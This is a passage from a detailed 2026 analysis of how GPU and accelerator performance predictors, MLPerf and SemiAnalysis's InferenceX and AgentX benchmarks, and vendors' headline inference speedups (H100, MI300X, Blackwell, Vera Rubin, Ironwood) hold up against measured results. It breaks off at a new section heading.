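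A faster GPU does not shorten the time needed to start each step on the GPU or the time the server's CPU spends on scheduling. Yao and colleagues tested AIConfigurator, a prediction tool that leaves out the CPU's work. Its median error for the time to the first token was 59%, even though it used measurements from the chip whose performance it was predicting.

Data-sheet values are too high, but this matters less for predicting speedups. In *TileSight*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the sustained performance of several chips. The A100, H200 and B200 reached 92–96% of their 16-bit peaks and 88–89% of their listed bandwidths. Because the shortfalls are similar, they mostly cancel in a ratio between two chips. For example, the B200's arithmetic speed is 2.41 times the H200's according to the data sheets and 2.35 times in the measurements.

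### Predictors that learn from measurements

Researchers have tried to close the remaining gap by measuring older chips and carrying the results over to newer ones. An early and influential attempt was Habitat, which Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021) presented in *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training*. The user runs one training step on a GPU they already own. Habitat times every operation and rescales it for the target GPU:

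new time = old time × (bandwidth ratio)^γ × (ratio of units × clock ratio)^(1 − γ)

Each ratio is the old chip's value divided by the new one's, and γ runs from 0 for an operation limited by arithmetic to 1 for one limited by memory. Some operations run different code on different GPUs, so Habitat uses small neural networks to predict those. Across five models and six GPUs, Habitat's average error was 11.8%. Scaling by peak arithmetic speed alone was far less accurate. In an example that started from a T4 GPU, its predictions were off by 42.5% to 64.9%.

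Habitat's neural networks predicted running times directly, and nothing stopped them from giving absurd answers for unfamiliar chips. Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan (2024) addressed this with NeuSight, in *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference*. NeuSight divides each operation into blocks, counts the rounds they need, and uses a neural network only to estimate utilisation:

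utilisation = α − β / number of rounds

The network calculates α and β from the operation's size and the chip's peak speed, bandwidth, memory size and cache size. Utilisation can't exceed 1, so no predicted speed can exceed the roofline. Lee and colleagues fitted NeuSight to five NVIDIA GPUs released between 2016 and 2020, then tested it on the H100, the L4 and the 80 GB A100. On these three, the average error was 8.1% and the largest 28.2%. The plain roofline's error across all the GPUs was about 31%.

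This test was easier than it looks. The 40 GB A100 was in the fitting data, and the 80 GB version differs from it only in memory. The main measurements also used 32-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is 67 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers. In a separate test of 16-bit matrix multiplication on the H100, the error was 13%.

For PipeWeave, Zhang and colleagues worked out from source code how each program divides its work, counted the operations for each type of circuit, and used a neural network to estimate the efficiency. They fitted the model to data from six GPUs and tested it on five others. For single operations, the average error was 6.1% on the first six and 11.4% on the other five. For whole language models, it was 8.5% and 10.7%. But the fitting data included the H800, which has the same number of processing units, clock speed and memory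 bandwidth as the H100, one of the five test GPUs. Only one of those five came from a generation missing from the fitting data.

In a harder test, Yao and colleagues fitted KernelSight-LM to the A100, L40S and H200 NVL, then predicted the speed of the GB200, a chip from the next generation, using its data sheet. The average error for single operations was 12.1%. When they simulated a whole server, the median error was 12.8% for the time per output token and 15.4% for the time to the first token. The median error for total throughput was only 3.0%, but this overstates the method's accuracy, because a lightly loaded server's throughput is just the rate at which requests come in, which any predictor can get right. At full load the error rose to 8%.

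In *WattGPU*, Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026) used only public specifications to predict GPU performance. They left out each of eight NVIDIA GPUs in turn and predicted its performance from the other seven. With simulated server traffic, the median latency error on the omitted GPU was at most 8.5%. The 42 language models tested had at most 27 billion weights, so this result is weak evidence of the method's accuracy for models that need a full rack of GPUs.

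### Errors on unseen chips

The table lists errors for whole models, with unseen chips in a separate column. Errors are averages unless marked otherwise. The last column gives the results a competing tool's developers got when they ran the same predictor.

| Predictor | Chips in the fitting data | Unseen chips | Rivals' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat (Yu and colleagues) | 11.8% | not given | 724%, unseen chips (Lee and colleagues) |
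| NeuSight (Lee and colleagues) | not given separately | 8.1% | 34%, unseen chips (Zhang and colleagues) |
| PipeWeave (Zhang and colleagues) | 8.5% | 10.7% | 32%, mostly unseen chips (Mo and colleagues) |
| KernelSight-LM (Yao and colleagues) | not given | 12.8% (median, time per token) | none |
| WattGPU (Fadel Argerich and colleagues) | not given | up to 8.5% (median) | none |

Every predictor that a rival has tested had at least three times the error reported in its own paper. The rivals had a reason to want this result, and their tests were not always fair. Lee and colleagues ran Habitat on much larger models than it was built for. Mo and colleagues had to extend PipeWeave to the B200, using communication data from the H800. But a buyer estimating the speed of a new model on a new chip is also using a predictor beyond what it was built for, and should expect an error closer to 30% than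 to 10%.

An error of that size can substantially change an estimated speedup. Suppose the old chip's speed is known and a tool predicts that a new one will be twice as fast. If the predicted time is off by 12%, the true speedup is about 1.8x or 2.2x, and if it is off by 30%, the true speedup is 1.4x or 2.6x.

A few minutes of measurements on the real chip improve predictions more than a better formula does. Mo and colleagues' TileSight uses short tests of the target chip's bandwidth and arithmetic speed, with nothing fitted to past GPUs. Its error was 12.35% for matrix multiplication on four NVIDIA GPUs and 13.5% for generating tokens with whole models on systems of up to 32 GPUs. On AMD's MI210, its error was 23.4%, only slightly better than a retrained NeuSight's 26.4%. Measurements on the GB200 cut KernelSight-LM's error for single operations from 12.1% to 3.8%.

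The same holds for chips other than GPUs. *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems* (2026) reports an average error of 2.15% on three generations of Google's TPU and on Amazon's Inferentia2. The method needs only two timed runs for each range of input lengths, but those runs must be on the target chip. Someone judging a chip that has only been announced therefore can't expect any of these low error rates.

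### What a slide withholds

A typical launch slide gives a speedup, a peak and perhaps a bandwidth. The predictors also need:

- the peak without sparsity, in the number format the model will use;
- the number of processing units, the clock speed and the cache sizes;
- the bandwidth and startup delay of the links between chips;
- the model, the batch size, and the lengths of prompts and answers;
- the code that will run on the chip, and the time the server's processor adds.

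Manufacturers usually publish the hardware details eventually. When Lee and colleagues wrote about Blackwell, NVIDIA had announced its peak speed, memory size and bandwidth, but not its number of units or cache size. Details of the code are harder to get. NVIDIA keeps the source of its main matrix library secret, so Zhang and colleagues had to assume that it divides work on a new GPU as it does on the most similar old one. Yao and colleagues reduced their prediction error for attention during token generation from 26.3% to 9.3%, largely by modelling the exact program that the serving software uses.

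Each generation of chips also behaves in some new ways. Blackwell has a special memory beside its Tensor Cores, which a formula for older chips doesn't account for. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) found that this memory accounts for most of the running time in programs dominated by matrix multiplication. Yao and colleagues found a related problem with attention, which typically took 3 to 3.5 times as long as the roofline estimate. This multiple varied up to 3.8-fold between chips, so older chips were a poor guide to attention's speed on the GB200. For matrix multiplication, the multiple was only about 1.3 and fairly stable. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), a survey from September, still lists prediction across chips as an unsolved problem.

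### Software that nobody has written yet

The biggest unknown is how quickly programmers will learn to use a new chip. Every efficiency in the fitting data was measured with a particular version of the software, often after years of tuning. Anyone who applies these efficiencies to a new chip assumes that its software is just as mature. The predicted speed is therefore likely to be too high at launch, but it may be too low a few years later if programmers have found uses for features that the old chips lacked.

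Software can change a chip's speed by far more than any error in the table for current tools. It made the A100 2.5 times as fast, and single programs can improve even more. Mo and colleagues used TileSight to find the faults in an attention program on the MI210, and fixing them cut its running time from 66.4 milliseconds to 7.4. Scaling the first measurement to predict speed on a new GPU would have carried over a ninefold error.

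Newer kinds of accelerator are more likely than NVIDIA's GPUs to run slower than their specifications suggest. Golden and colleagues found that compiling a program could take up to 5,000 times as long on them as on a GPU, and they named programmability as a main bottleneck. A buyer can still use the specification to estimate what such a chip might eventually do, but needs a test on the real chip to learn how fast it will be in the first year.

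## Benchmarks with shared rules and independent tests

A buyer who can't borrow a chip can turn to public tests over which the manufacturer has less control, mainly MLPerf and SemiAnalysis's InferenceX.

### How an MLPerf result comes about

MLCommons runs separate MLPerf suites for training and inference, each with a new round about twice a year. The latest are Inference v6.1, from September 2026, and Training v6.1, from November.

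In training, chance affects how quickly a model reaches the target quality, so submitters repeat the run several times, drop the fastest and slowest times, and average the rest.

For inference, submitters measure throughput in fixed scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are waiting at the start and only total output counts. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the system must answer nearly all of them within a time limit. The model must also keep a set share of its original accuracy, typically 99%.

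The closed division is for comparing systems. Submitters run the same model on the same data, and in training they may adjust only a short list of settings. In the open division, they may change the model or the training procedure, so a fast result may come from a better method rather than a faster chip.

Before MLCommons publishes a round of results, submitters hand in their code and logs and check one another's entries. Because they are competitors, they have a strong motive to find mistakes. MLCommons sometimes modifies results after publication, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*.

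MLCommons also restricts how companies advertise results. They have to identify the round and entries they are quoting and say if MLCommons hasn't verified a result. The footnote to Koparkar's claim of more than 10x the throughput per watt for Vera Rubin shows how useful these details can be. The claim comes from running Kimi K3, a large open model, on MLPerf Endpoints, a new suite that tests agentic inference and checks that the agents still complete their tasks correctly. The last two rows of the table follow from the figures in the footnote.

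| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens/s | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens/s per user, including the initial wait | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Nine in ten first tokens arrive within | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens/s per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens/s per chip | 1,294 | 46 |

The ratio is 11x per kilowatt, so the claim follows from the measurements. The ratio per chip is 28x, because each Vera Rubin chip accounts for about 2.5 times as much power as each GB300 chip. The comparison required at least 50 tokens per second per user, and the GB300 system delivered 56, so it could probably have served a few more users, which would have narrowed the gap. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result. The Vera Rubin result was provisional and could still change in peer review.

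### What the rules leave open

MLPerf lets submitters choose the number format, as long as the model reaches the target. This is why NVIDIA's 1.9x gain on Llama 3.1 405B could combine a newer chip with a move to 4-bit numbers. AMD has since made the same move, using its own 4-bit training recipe for both language models it entered in June (AMD, 2026).

Entrants can also choose how many chips to use, and that choice largely determines who gets the record. In November 2025, NVIDIA held the fastest time on every training test, using between 64 and 5,120 GPUs depending on the test. Its largest entry grew to 8,192 GPUs in June 2026, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*, and to 10,240 in November. Larger groups finish sooner but use their chips less efficiently. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B in 64.6 minutes with 512 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and in 10 minutes with 5,120 Blackwell GPUs. The larger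 run used ten times as many chips but was only 6.5 times as fast, partly because Blackwell is slower than Blackwell Ultra.

The same caution applies to inference. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD took first place on DeepSeek R1 in September with 512 MI355X chips, in both the offline and server scenarios. NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 entries used 288 chips. With 1.78 times as many chips, AMD would need a lead of more than 78% to be ahead per chip.

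Comparisons at equal chip counts are more informative. NVIDIA (2026) published one for all seven tests in Training v6.1:

| Test | Chips of each type | Vera Rubin / GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 1,024 | 2x |
| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4x |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6x |
| FLUX.1 (images) | 72 | 1.5x |
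| DLRMv4 (recommendations) | 128 | 1.4x |

The headline was "up to 2x", but the median speedup is 1.5x. The 2x is rounded up from 1.94x, the ratio of the two training times (8.03 and 4.14 minutes). Still, anyone can see the whole range of results, which most launch slides don't show.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of chip. In the April 2026 inference round, Red Hat ran an image-and-text model, Qwen3-VL, on NVIDIA's B200 and beat the best entry on the newer B300 by 50% in the server scenario. A reader comparing only those two entries would have wrongly ranked the B200 above the B300. Results on AMD's chips varied much less in that round, with nine partner companies coming within 4% of AMD's own results, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. This is decent evidence that customers can reproduce AMD's figures on their own machines, at least with AMD's software.

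Finally, companies choose which tests to enter. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* noted that in April only NVIDIA had results for every model. AMD skipped DeepSeek R1, the test it would lead five months later, and Google didn't enter its Ironwood TPU. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the results only partially comparable because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had used different configurations, models and scenarios. MLCommons doesn't name an overall winner, but it publishes a short statement from each submitter. Its *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026) warns that these statements aren't MLCommons' own views.

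Google (2026) published 10 results in the November training round, on Ironwood and on NVIDIA GPUs. One was for the new reinforcement-learning test, in which a model writes code, gets a score and learns from it. Eastmoney's *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) gives Google's time as 18.02 minutes on 640 Ironwood chips. NVIDIA took 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs. Multiplying chips by minutes gives about 11,500 for Google and 10,700 for NVIDIA, so each Vera Rubin GPU did only about 8% more work per minute than each Ironwood chip.

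That is surprisingly close, given that Rubin's 4-bit training peak is more than seven times Ironwood's 8-bit peak. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NVIDIA, since 1,024 chips lose more time to communication than 640 do. But much of reinforcement learning is generating answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth than on peak arithmetic speed. Vera Rubin's gain over the GB300 was also smaller on this test than on most others.

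### InferenceMAX and the whole curve

MLPerf's rounds are months apart, and a single throughput figure describes only one operating point. SemiAnalysis designed its own benchmark to avoid both limits. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced it in October 2025, with nightly tests on hundreds of chips. The firm had renamed it InferenceX by February 2026.

In each test, one program runs the model on the chips and another sends it requests, keeping a set number in progress. The testers start with a few simultaneous requests, measure throughput and interactivity, and repeat the test with more. They also vary the number of chips that share the model. Then they discard every configuration that another one beats on both measures. Suppose three hypothetical configurations give 9,000 tokens per second per chip at 30 tokens per second for each user, 5,000 at 60, and 4,500 at 50.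 The testers would discard the third because the second gives both more output per chip and faster answers. The remaining points form a curve, called the Pareto frontier, from which readers can pick the operating point they need.

The original version used three combinations of prompt and answer length, to represent chat, reasoning and summarization:

| Use | Prompt (tokens) | Answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
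| Chat | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Reasoning | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Summarization | 8,192 | 1,024 |

SemiAnalysis asked AMD and NVIDIA to submit configurations close to the ones in their public documentation. It also picked one open-source serving program for each model, partly to save computing time and partly to keep the developers of rival programs from fighting over the results. These restrictions make it less likely that a company will submit software built specially for the benchmark, but a company can still benefit from knowing the rules well. NVIDIA's DeepSeek entry included a warm-up phase before timing began. AMD, which hadn't realized it could do the same, noticed late in the process and asked whether warm-up was allowed. SemiAnalysis accepted the blame for the unclear rule. All three agreed to ban warm-up for the time being and to make the test up to five times longer, so that the slow start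 would affect the results less.

SemiAnalysis no longer runs every test nightly because there are now too many combinations of chip, model and software. It repeats a test only when the test's configuration changes, so two points on the same chart can be months apart, and a reader has to check their dates.

### How far software alone moves a result

Repeated tests on the same chips directly measure how much software contributes to a speedup. Patel and colleagues reported the changes over the benchmark's first four months. The table also includes one MLPerf comparison reported by HardverFokusz.hu.

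| Hardware and software | Period | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, SGLang | December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2x at equal interactivity |
| NVIDIA B200, SGLang | October 2025 to February 2026 | up to about 2x at some interactivity levels |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72, TensorRT-LLM | just over a month | 20% at maximum throughput |
| NVIDIA H200, TensorRT-LLM | October 2025 to February 2026 | none |
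| NVIDIA systems in MLPerf Inference | April to September 2026 | up to 1.6x |

SGLang and TensorRT-LLM are programs for running language models. The MI355X and H200 rows, like most of the others, come from DeepSeek R1.

The MI355X result means a ranking could reverse within two months. If a rival chip was 1.5 times as fast as the MI355X in December and its software did not improve, it was 25% slower by the end of January. Patel and colleagues attribute the H200's unchanged performance to its mature software, which already came close to the chip's limit for this task. A new chip usually has more room for improvement than an old one, so a test in the new chip's launch month tends to understate its eventual lead over an older chip with mature software.

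Software can also get worse. At first, AMD supplied its own modified versions of the serving programs, and the official vLLM release apparently lacked some of its improvements for the MI325X. Patel and colleagues warn that AMD runs from before about January 2026 aren't directly comparable with later ones. For one OpenAI model, the MI355X still needed AMD's modified version in February, because the official one crashed.

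Some of AMD's problems came from combining improvements that worked well separately. These were processing prompts and generating answers on separate groups of chips, spreading a model's specialized parts, called experts, over many chips, and using 4-bit numbers. With separate groups and 8-bit numbers, the MI355X was competitive with the B200 when both ran SGLang, but it fell far behind with 4-bit numbers. Multiplying the gains from separate tests would have greatly overestimated the speed of AMD's system.

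### AgentX and recorded coding sessions

The fixed-length tests used random prompts, so the chip had to process every prompt from scratch. The designers knew this was unrealistic. A real coding agent resends its whole history at every step, and a server that still has the KV cache from the last step can skip most of the work. Quilici and colleagues, who released AgentX in August 2026, put the share of its tokens already in the cache above 95%. At that rate, a 100,000-token prompt leaves fewer than 5,000 tokens to process. The bottleneck moves from arithmetic toward storing the caches, reading them and sending each request to the chip that has the right one.

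SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset, which comes from recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis replaces the private text with synthetic text but keeps the lengths of prompts and answers, the pauses between steps, the overlap between successive prompts, and the points where an agent starts helper agents and waits for them. The testers set the number of sessions running at once. Several rules keep the results comparable:

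- A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes, after a warm-up that fills the caches.
- Each replayed conversation starts with a unique marker, so a server can't gain speed by reusing the cache of an identical conversation.
- The system has to produce answers of the recorded length and can't stop early.
- The pauses stay as recorded, except that the program shortens any time when every session is idle to 10 seconds.

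Because the text is synthetic, the replay measures the speed of the work but not its quality. Quilici and colleagues say they check accuracy separately for every point. MLPerf Endpoints instead tests whether the agents finish their tasks.

On the first AgentX results, Quilici and colleagues wrote that NVIDIA did very well on many leading models, while AMD did well on some in specific comparisons. The bigger change in the rankings came from Google. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) had published the first third-party inference results for Ironwood in September, on the older fixed-length test. With 8-bit numbers on the model Qwen3.5, Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300. In November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, added AgentX results for four models:

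| Model | Ironwood's result |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.2 to 2.7 times the tokens per dollar of the B200, B300 and MI355X, all in 8-bit numbers |
| Kimi K3 | 1.15 to 2.5 times the tokens per dollar of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X; competitive with the GB300 NVL72 |
| Qwen3.5 | ahead of the GB300 NVL72 in 8-bit numbers at every interactivity level; level with it when NVIDIA used 4-bit numbers |
| Muse Spark Open | competitive per dollar |

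On GLM-5.2, NVIDIA still came out ahead by using 4-bit numbers, though Shan and colleagues say this costs some accuracy.

Both the test and Google's software changed between September and November, so the new workload cannot be credited with the whole change. In September, the software processed prompts and generated answers on the same chips. By November, it could use separate chips for the two tasks on Qwen3.5, as NVIDIA's software already could.

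NVIDIA also responded to Google's first AgentX result, having engineers and AI agents work nights and weekends, according to Shan and colleagues. Its first new submission for the GB300 was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood over most of the curve, though Shan and colleagues thought NVIDIA might regain a slight lead with 4-bit numbers. A ranking on AgentX thus partly reflects how many engineers each company has assigned to it that month. Customers benefit if the improvements also speed up their own programs. Quilici and colleagues think most of them do, and count more than 70 changes to public serving software that used AgentX as a guide.

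### Other testers

Artificial Analysis, a firm better known for ranking AI models, also tests hardware. It compares data-center systems at the scale of a single server, a rack and a cluster, and measures throughput, response time, cost and power. Its benchmark for agents is AgentPerf, which NVIDIA cites alongside AgentX as independent evidence of Vera Rubin's lead. A second firm's tests are valuable because a configuration tuned for one benchmark may not do as well on another.

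Academic researchers cover some hardware that commercial testers leave out. For example, Golden and colleagues' comparison includes Groq chips, which aren't on InferenceX's list.

### How independent the testers are

Google's engineers helped tune the Ironwood runs, as NVIDIA's and AMD's engineers do for their own chips. NVIDIA also maintains AIPerf, the program that replays the AgentX sessions and takes the measurements. One competitor therefore has a role in building the measurement tool, though the code is open and AMD and Google can inspect it.

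SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions and research on the chip industry, and its November article on Ironwood promotes its paid estimates of TPU shipments. The firm also needs access to new machines, which could make it reluctant to offend the companies that supply them. Its published results show little sign of that reluctance. In February it called AMD's 4-bit performance uncompetitive when AMD combined all the main techniques, and in November it reported NVIDIA's loss to Google and criticized NVIDIA's bureaucracy at length.

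Open records are the better safeguard. Every point on the InferenceX dashboard links to a public run with its settings and logs, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat it. The detailed files disappear after 90 days, but the results stay in the database. Open records make it hard to invent a number or hide a setting, but readers can't tell from them whether the losing chip could have been configured better. Rival manufacturers are the main check on that, as they are in MLPerf, and NVIDIA's new submission against Ironwood is an example. A chip doesn't have this protection if its manufacturer takes no interest in the benchmark.

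Google's September results were also harder to repeat than most because the tests used software in private beta. SemiAnalysis expected Google to release that software as open source around October.

Results per dollar need more caution than results per chip because they depend on prices as well as measurements. SemiAnalysis estimates what a system costs to own, using different figures for Google and for outside customers. If Ironwood chips cost a customer 50% more than SemiAnalysis estimated, and NVIDIA's chips cost what it estimated, Ironwood's 50% advantage from September would disappear. Large buyers negotiate their prices privately, so they should apply their own costs to the throughput figures.

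### Promised results and actual ones

SemiAnalysis has repeatedly announced new chips for its benchmark before it could deliver them. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Chip | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | In October 2025, TPU results within two months | Fixed-length results in September 2026, AgentX results in November |
| Amazon Trainium | In October 2025, results within two months; in February 2026, Trainium3 later in the year | None; still "soon" in November |
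| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | In August 2026, AgentX results later that month | On InferenceX's list, with published AgentX results |
| AMD MI455X | In August 2026, results later in the year | Not on InferenceX's list in late November |

Ironwood was about nine months late to InferenceX, and Trainium is a year late. Neither delay had much to do with how many people use the chips. Anthropic alone had committed to more than a million TPUs, by SemiAnalysis's count. InferenceX also lists OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, but no Chinese accelerator, so buyers and forecasters can't use its curves to check the specifications of Huawei's chips.

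Among the newest chips, Vera Rubin has the fullest public record. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported that it first appeared in the September round. According to HardverFokusz.hu, 72 of the chips were 95% faster than the GB300 in that round. By November, Vera Rubin also had results in MLPerf Training, MLPerf Endpoints and AgentX.

The only test result for the MI455X so far comes from AMD. *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026) reports 21,333 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1 in MLPerf's offline scenario, up to 30% above the published figure for Vera Rubin, according to AMD. Offline tests put no limit on waiting time, so this lead is relevant to someone processing documents overnight but is little guide to performance for a chatbot or a coding agent, whose users need fast answers.

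## Manufacturers' headline claims examined

NVIDIA has announced an inference speedup for each of its last three chip generations: up to 30x for the H100 over the A100, up to 30x for Blackwell over the H100, and 10x per megawatt for Vera Rubin over Blackwell. Together these multiply to 9,000x. Memory bandwidth per chip rose only about tenfold over the same three steps, and Vera Rubin's 4-bit peak is about 160 times the A100's 16-bit peak. Most of each speedup must therefore have come from the configurations compared. That doesn't make the claims false, and one turned out to be too low for some uses.

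### The H100 and a model too big for one A100 server

In 2022, NVIDIA projected that the H100 would deliver up to 30 times the A100's inference performance on the largest models. Its example was a chatbot based on Megatron, a language model with 530 billion weights. According to the footnote, prompts had 128 tokens and answers had 20. InfiniBand, a common data-center network, connected the A100s, while the H100s also had NVIDIA's faster NVLink Switch.

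The chips' specifications explain about a third of the claimed 30x speedup, assuming NVIDIA compared 16 A100s using 16-bit numbers with 32 H100s using 8-bit numbers. In 16-bit numbers, the model's weights take up 1,060 GB, which just fits in the 16 A100s' combined 1,280 GB of memory.

- Faster arithmetic contributes 3.2x.
- The move to 8-bit numbers contributes 2x.
- Doubling the number of chips contributes about 1.7x. To process 512 tokens, the 32 H100s need 8.5 milliseconds for arithmetic and 9.5 milliseconds to exchange results, so the exchange is the bottleneck.

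The product is about 11x if the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time, and closer to 9x if the two only partly overlap.

Memory capacity and slow links could explain the rest. After loading the weights, the 16 A100s have 220 GB left for caches, enough for about 170 users. That is barely enough to keep their arithmetic units busy. NVIDIA's standard A100 server also linked only eight chips. Between servers, each chip had about a twelfth of the bandwidth it had within one. The result depends heavily on how the A100s coped with these limits:

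| Assumption about the 16 A100s | Gain from 32 H100s |
|---|---|
| Fast links between all 16, and all the spare memory is usable | 11x |
| Fast links, but only half the spare memory is usable | 21x |
| Two servers, with every layer split across both | 35x |
| Two servers, with half the layers on each | 21x |

In the third row, the A100s spend about 110 milliseconds per step exchanging results over the slow network. Engineers can avoid most of that by putting half the layers on each server, so that the servers exchange data only once per step. But keeping both servers busy then requires dividing the users into two smaller batches.

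The model, the text lengths and the types of network come from NVIDIA, but the number of chips, the batch sizes, the usable memory and the way the model was split are guesses. The 8-bit format is also partly a guess, because the H100 can mix 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. If half the work stayed in 16-bit, the 35x figure would drop to about 23x.

The reconstruction also compares 32 new chips with 16 old ones. If NVIDIA was counting output per chip, every gain in the table halves and none reaches 30x. A strict limit on response time could raise the per-chip gain to 30x by forcing the A100s to run very small batches.

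InferenceX doesn't cover the A100, so its results can't be used to check NVIDIA's 30x claim. For a model that fits on one chip of either type, the data sheets suggest a speedup of 1.6x to 3.2x in the same number format. NVIDIA limited its claim to the largest models, so a company with a smaller one had no reason to expect anything near 30x.

### The MI300X against the H100

In December 2023, AMD and NVIDIA published conflicting comparisons of AMD's MI300X and NVIDIA's H100. At the MI300X's launch, AMD said that a server with eight of them ran the language model Llama 2 70B 1.4 times as fast as a server with eight H100s. AMD used 16-bit numbers and the open-source program vLLM on both servers. NVIDIA replied a week later that AMD had not used optimized software and that the H100 was twice as fast when properly tested. NVIDIA's own tests used its TensorRT-LLM software and 8-bit numbers.

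AMD then published new measurements of response time. With vLLM on both servers, the MI300X's lead had grown to 2.1x. With TensorRT-LLM on the H100, it was 1.3x. These figures show how much each company's software contributed:

- Switching from vLLM to TensorRT-LLM made the H100 about 1.6 times as fast (2.1 / 1.3).
- AMD's improvements since its launch tests made the MI300X about 1.5 times as fast (2.1 / 1.4), if the H100's result with vLLM had not changed.

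Either change is larger than the 1.4x lead that started the dispute.

Batch size mattered even more. NVIDIA reported that its server took 1.7 seconds to answer one request at a time, or about 0.6 requests per second. With a limit of 2.5 seconds per request, the server processed requests in batches and answered more than five per second. Allowing up to 0.8 seconds more per request therefore raised throughput more than eightfold. AMD objected that it had published relative response times and NVIDIA had responded with throughput, and that results using 8-bit numbers on the H100 were compared with results using 16-bit numbers on the MI300X.

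NVIDIA was right that the test should have used TensorRT-LLM. Anyone who bought H100s could use that software, so a test without it understated the performance they would get. AMD was right to object to NVIDIA's use of batching and 8-bit numbers, because comparing that result with one that used neither can't show which chip is faster. A useful test would have let both companies choose their software and number format, then measured throughput at the same response time and accuracy.

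Software still reverses rankings between the two companies. Quilici and colleagues compared AMD's MI355X with NVIDIA's B200 in August 2026, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded coding sessions:

| Software on the MI355X | Software on the B200 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang | vLLM, before August 21 | Level on performance per dollar |
| SGLang | vLLM, after August 21 | B200 ahead on performance per dollar |
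| ATOM, AMD's own program | vLLM | MI355X ahead on total response time |
| ATOM | SGLang | B200 ahead on total response time |

The change on August 21 came from improvements to vLLM by NVIDIA and Inferact, a company that works on the program. The hardware stayed the same.

NVIDIA argued in 2023 that each chip should run its fastest software, and by that standard AMD can use ATOM in its benchmarks. But Quilici and colleagues report that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in production because it lacks many features they need. Companies already use TensorRT-LLM to serve paying customers. A manufacturer's own software is fair to use in a benchmark if customers can also use it in production.

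### Blackwell's 30x

Jensen Huang's 2024 claim that Blackwell could deliver up to 30 times the H100's performance had a footnote listing the conditions. The model had 1.8 trillion weights, prompts had 32,768 tokens and answers had 1,024. The system had to produce a token for each user every 50 milliseconds, or 20 tokens per second. NVIDIA compared the GB200 NVL72 with H100 servers connected by InfiniBand.

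SemiAnalysis criticized the claim at the time for comparing a reasonable case for the GB200, in 4-bit numbers, with the worst case for the older chips, in 8-bit numbers. Two years later, Patel and colleagues tested the chips on InferenceX using DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion weights. They concluded that Huang had promised too little.

| Tokens/s per user | Comparison | Gain over the H100 |
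|---|---|---|
| 40 | Blackwell, tokens per dollar | 9.7x |
| 75 | GB200, throughput per chip | up to 55x |
| 116 | GB200 in FP4 against H100 in FP8, throughput per chip | up to 98x |
| 116 | GB300 in FP4 against H100 in FP8, throughput per chip | up to 100x |
| 116 | Blackwell, tokens per dollar | 65x |

The InferenceX results clearly exceed the 30x gain that Huang promised when measured at 75 tokens per second and above, but probably not at 40. At 116 tokens per second, the gain per chip is about 1.5 times the gain per dollar, because Blackwell costs more to own. Applying that ratio to the gain per dollar at 40 tokens per second gives about 15x per chip, half of the promised gain.

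NVIDIA's footnote specified 20 tokens per second, where the gain on DeepSeek R1 is probably smaller still. But the model in NVIDIA's example was more than twice as large as R1, and its weights would fill at least three H100 servers even at 8-bit precision. The InferenceX results therefore don't test NVIDIA's projection for that example, though they show that customers who wanted more than 20 tokens per second could gain far more than 30x.

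Blackwell's specifications explain only part of these gains. Each GB200 chip has about 2.4 times the H100's memory bandwidth and 2.3 times its arithmetic speed in the same number format. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers roughly doubles both advantages. That gives a factor of about 5, which leaves a further factor of 11 to explain at 75 tokens per second and 20 at 116.

The links between chips explain much of this. Stored in 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek R1's weights don't fit in the 640 GB of memory in one eight-chip H100 server, so at least two servers have to share the model over InfiniBand. Patel and colleagues put the bandwidth between chips in an NVL72 rack at 7 to 10 times that of the network between servers. Faster links let more chips share one copy of the model. At the same precision, each chip reads about 21 GB of weights per step when 32 chips share a copy, compared with about 84 GB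 when eight do. The larger group can therefore finish each step much faster, as long as the links are fast enough.

The GB300's maximum gain over the H100 was 100x when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers and still 65x when both chips used 8-bit numbers, so the number format contributed relatively little. Outdated software wasn't a major factor either, because Patel and colleagues gave the H100 strong software that separates prompt processing from answering and spreads the model across many chips.

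### Why ratios balloon at the edge of a system's range

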